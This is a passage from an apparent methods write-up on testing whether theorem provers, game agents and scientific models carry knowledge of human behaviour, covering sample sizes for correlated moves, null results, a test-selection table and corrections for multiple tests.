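These items must be independent, but moves from the same game are not. They share two players, an opening and often a plan, so if the baseline predicts a player badly on one move, it will probably do so on the next. With *m* moves per game and a correlation *r* between the differences within a game, the tester has to multiply the number of moves by 1 + (m − 1)r. For 40 moves per game and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 4.9, so the tester needs about 34,600 moves, or 865 games.

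Because moves within a game are correlated, 177 games provide only as much information as about 1,400 independent moves. The smallest gain a test on those games can reliably detect is 0.11 bits, not the 0.05 bits calculated by ignoring the correlation. A simple remedy is to average the differences within each game and treat the game as the item. The same applies to belief stories built from one template, consecutive days in one city, and many games by one player.

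A null result shows only that any knowledge the model has probably adds less to its score than the smallest gain the test could reliably detect. It doesn't rule out knowledge that the encoding fails to elicit or that the model's output doesn't reveal.

### Which test suits which model

The table matches the tests to the three types of model. If a model can't take a task in its own format, a translator may make an observer or player task possible, with the controls described above.

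| Model | Test | What the test needs | Social knowledge it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | Choice between rival axioms about belief, or the surprise of each | A story in formulas, with and without names; proofs of equal length | How agents in general act, though without names a rule about memory cells fits too |
| Theorem prover | Compression of English placed in comments | A prover that writes symbol by symbol; a control model; matched text that isn't about people | Human culture and language |
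| Game agent | Matched histories with an informed and a misinformed opponent | A game with hidden information; positions where the best move differs | How agents in general act |
| Game agent | Play with copies, non-human strangers and human-like partners | A cooperative game; artificial partners as skilled as the human-like ones | How humans behave in the game |
| Game agent | Prediction of human moves | Move probabilities; game records from outside the training data; a strong, flattened baseline | How humans behave in the game |
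| Scientific model | Same input with a different date, or a forecast across a holiday | A quantity that depends on human activity; a measured or seasonal baseline | How humans behave in the domain |
| Scientific model | Prediction of what researchers choose to make or study | Probabilities for each option; evidence of what nature alone would favour | How humans behave in the domain |
| Scientific model that accepts tables | Prediction of choices between gambles | Records of people's choices; expected value as a baseline; few example rows | How humans choose |
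| Scientific model that accepts bytes or symbols | Compression of human text | Probabilities for the next symbol; a control model; matched text that isn't about people | Human culture and language |

Few of these tests measure what a model knows about people's beliefs, and none of those listed for scientific models does. A tester could give a forecasting model an observer task by supplying an agent's position as a series of numbers, once for a case where the agent sees an object move and once for a case where its view is blocked. But the numbers would also have to represent the object and the obstacle, and a frozen model would have no basis for interpreting them that way.

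Covering all three kinds of social knowledge takes several tests, which increases the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. At 0.5% per test, the factor of 2.8 rises to about 3.65, and detecting the same gain of 0.05 bits takes about 12,000 independent items instead of 7,056.
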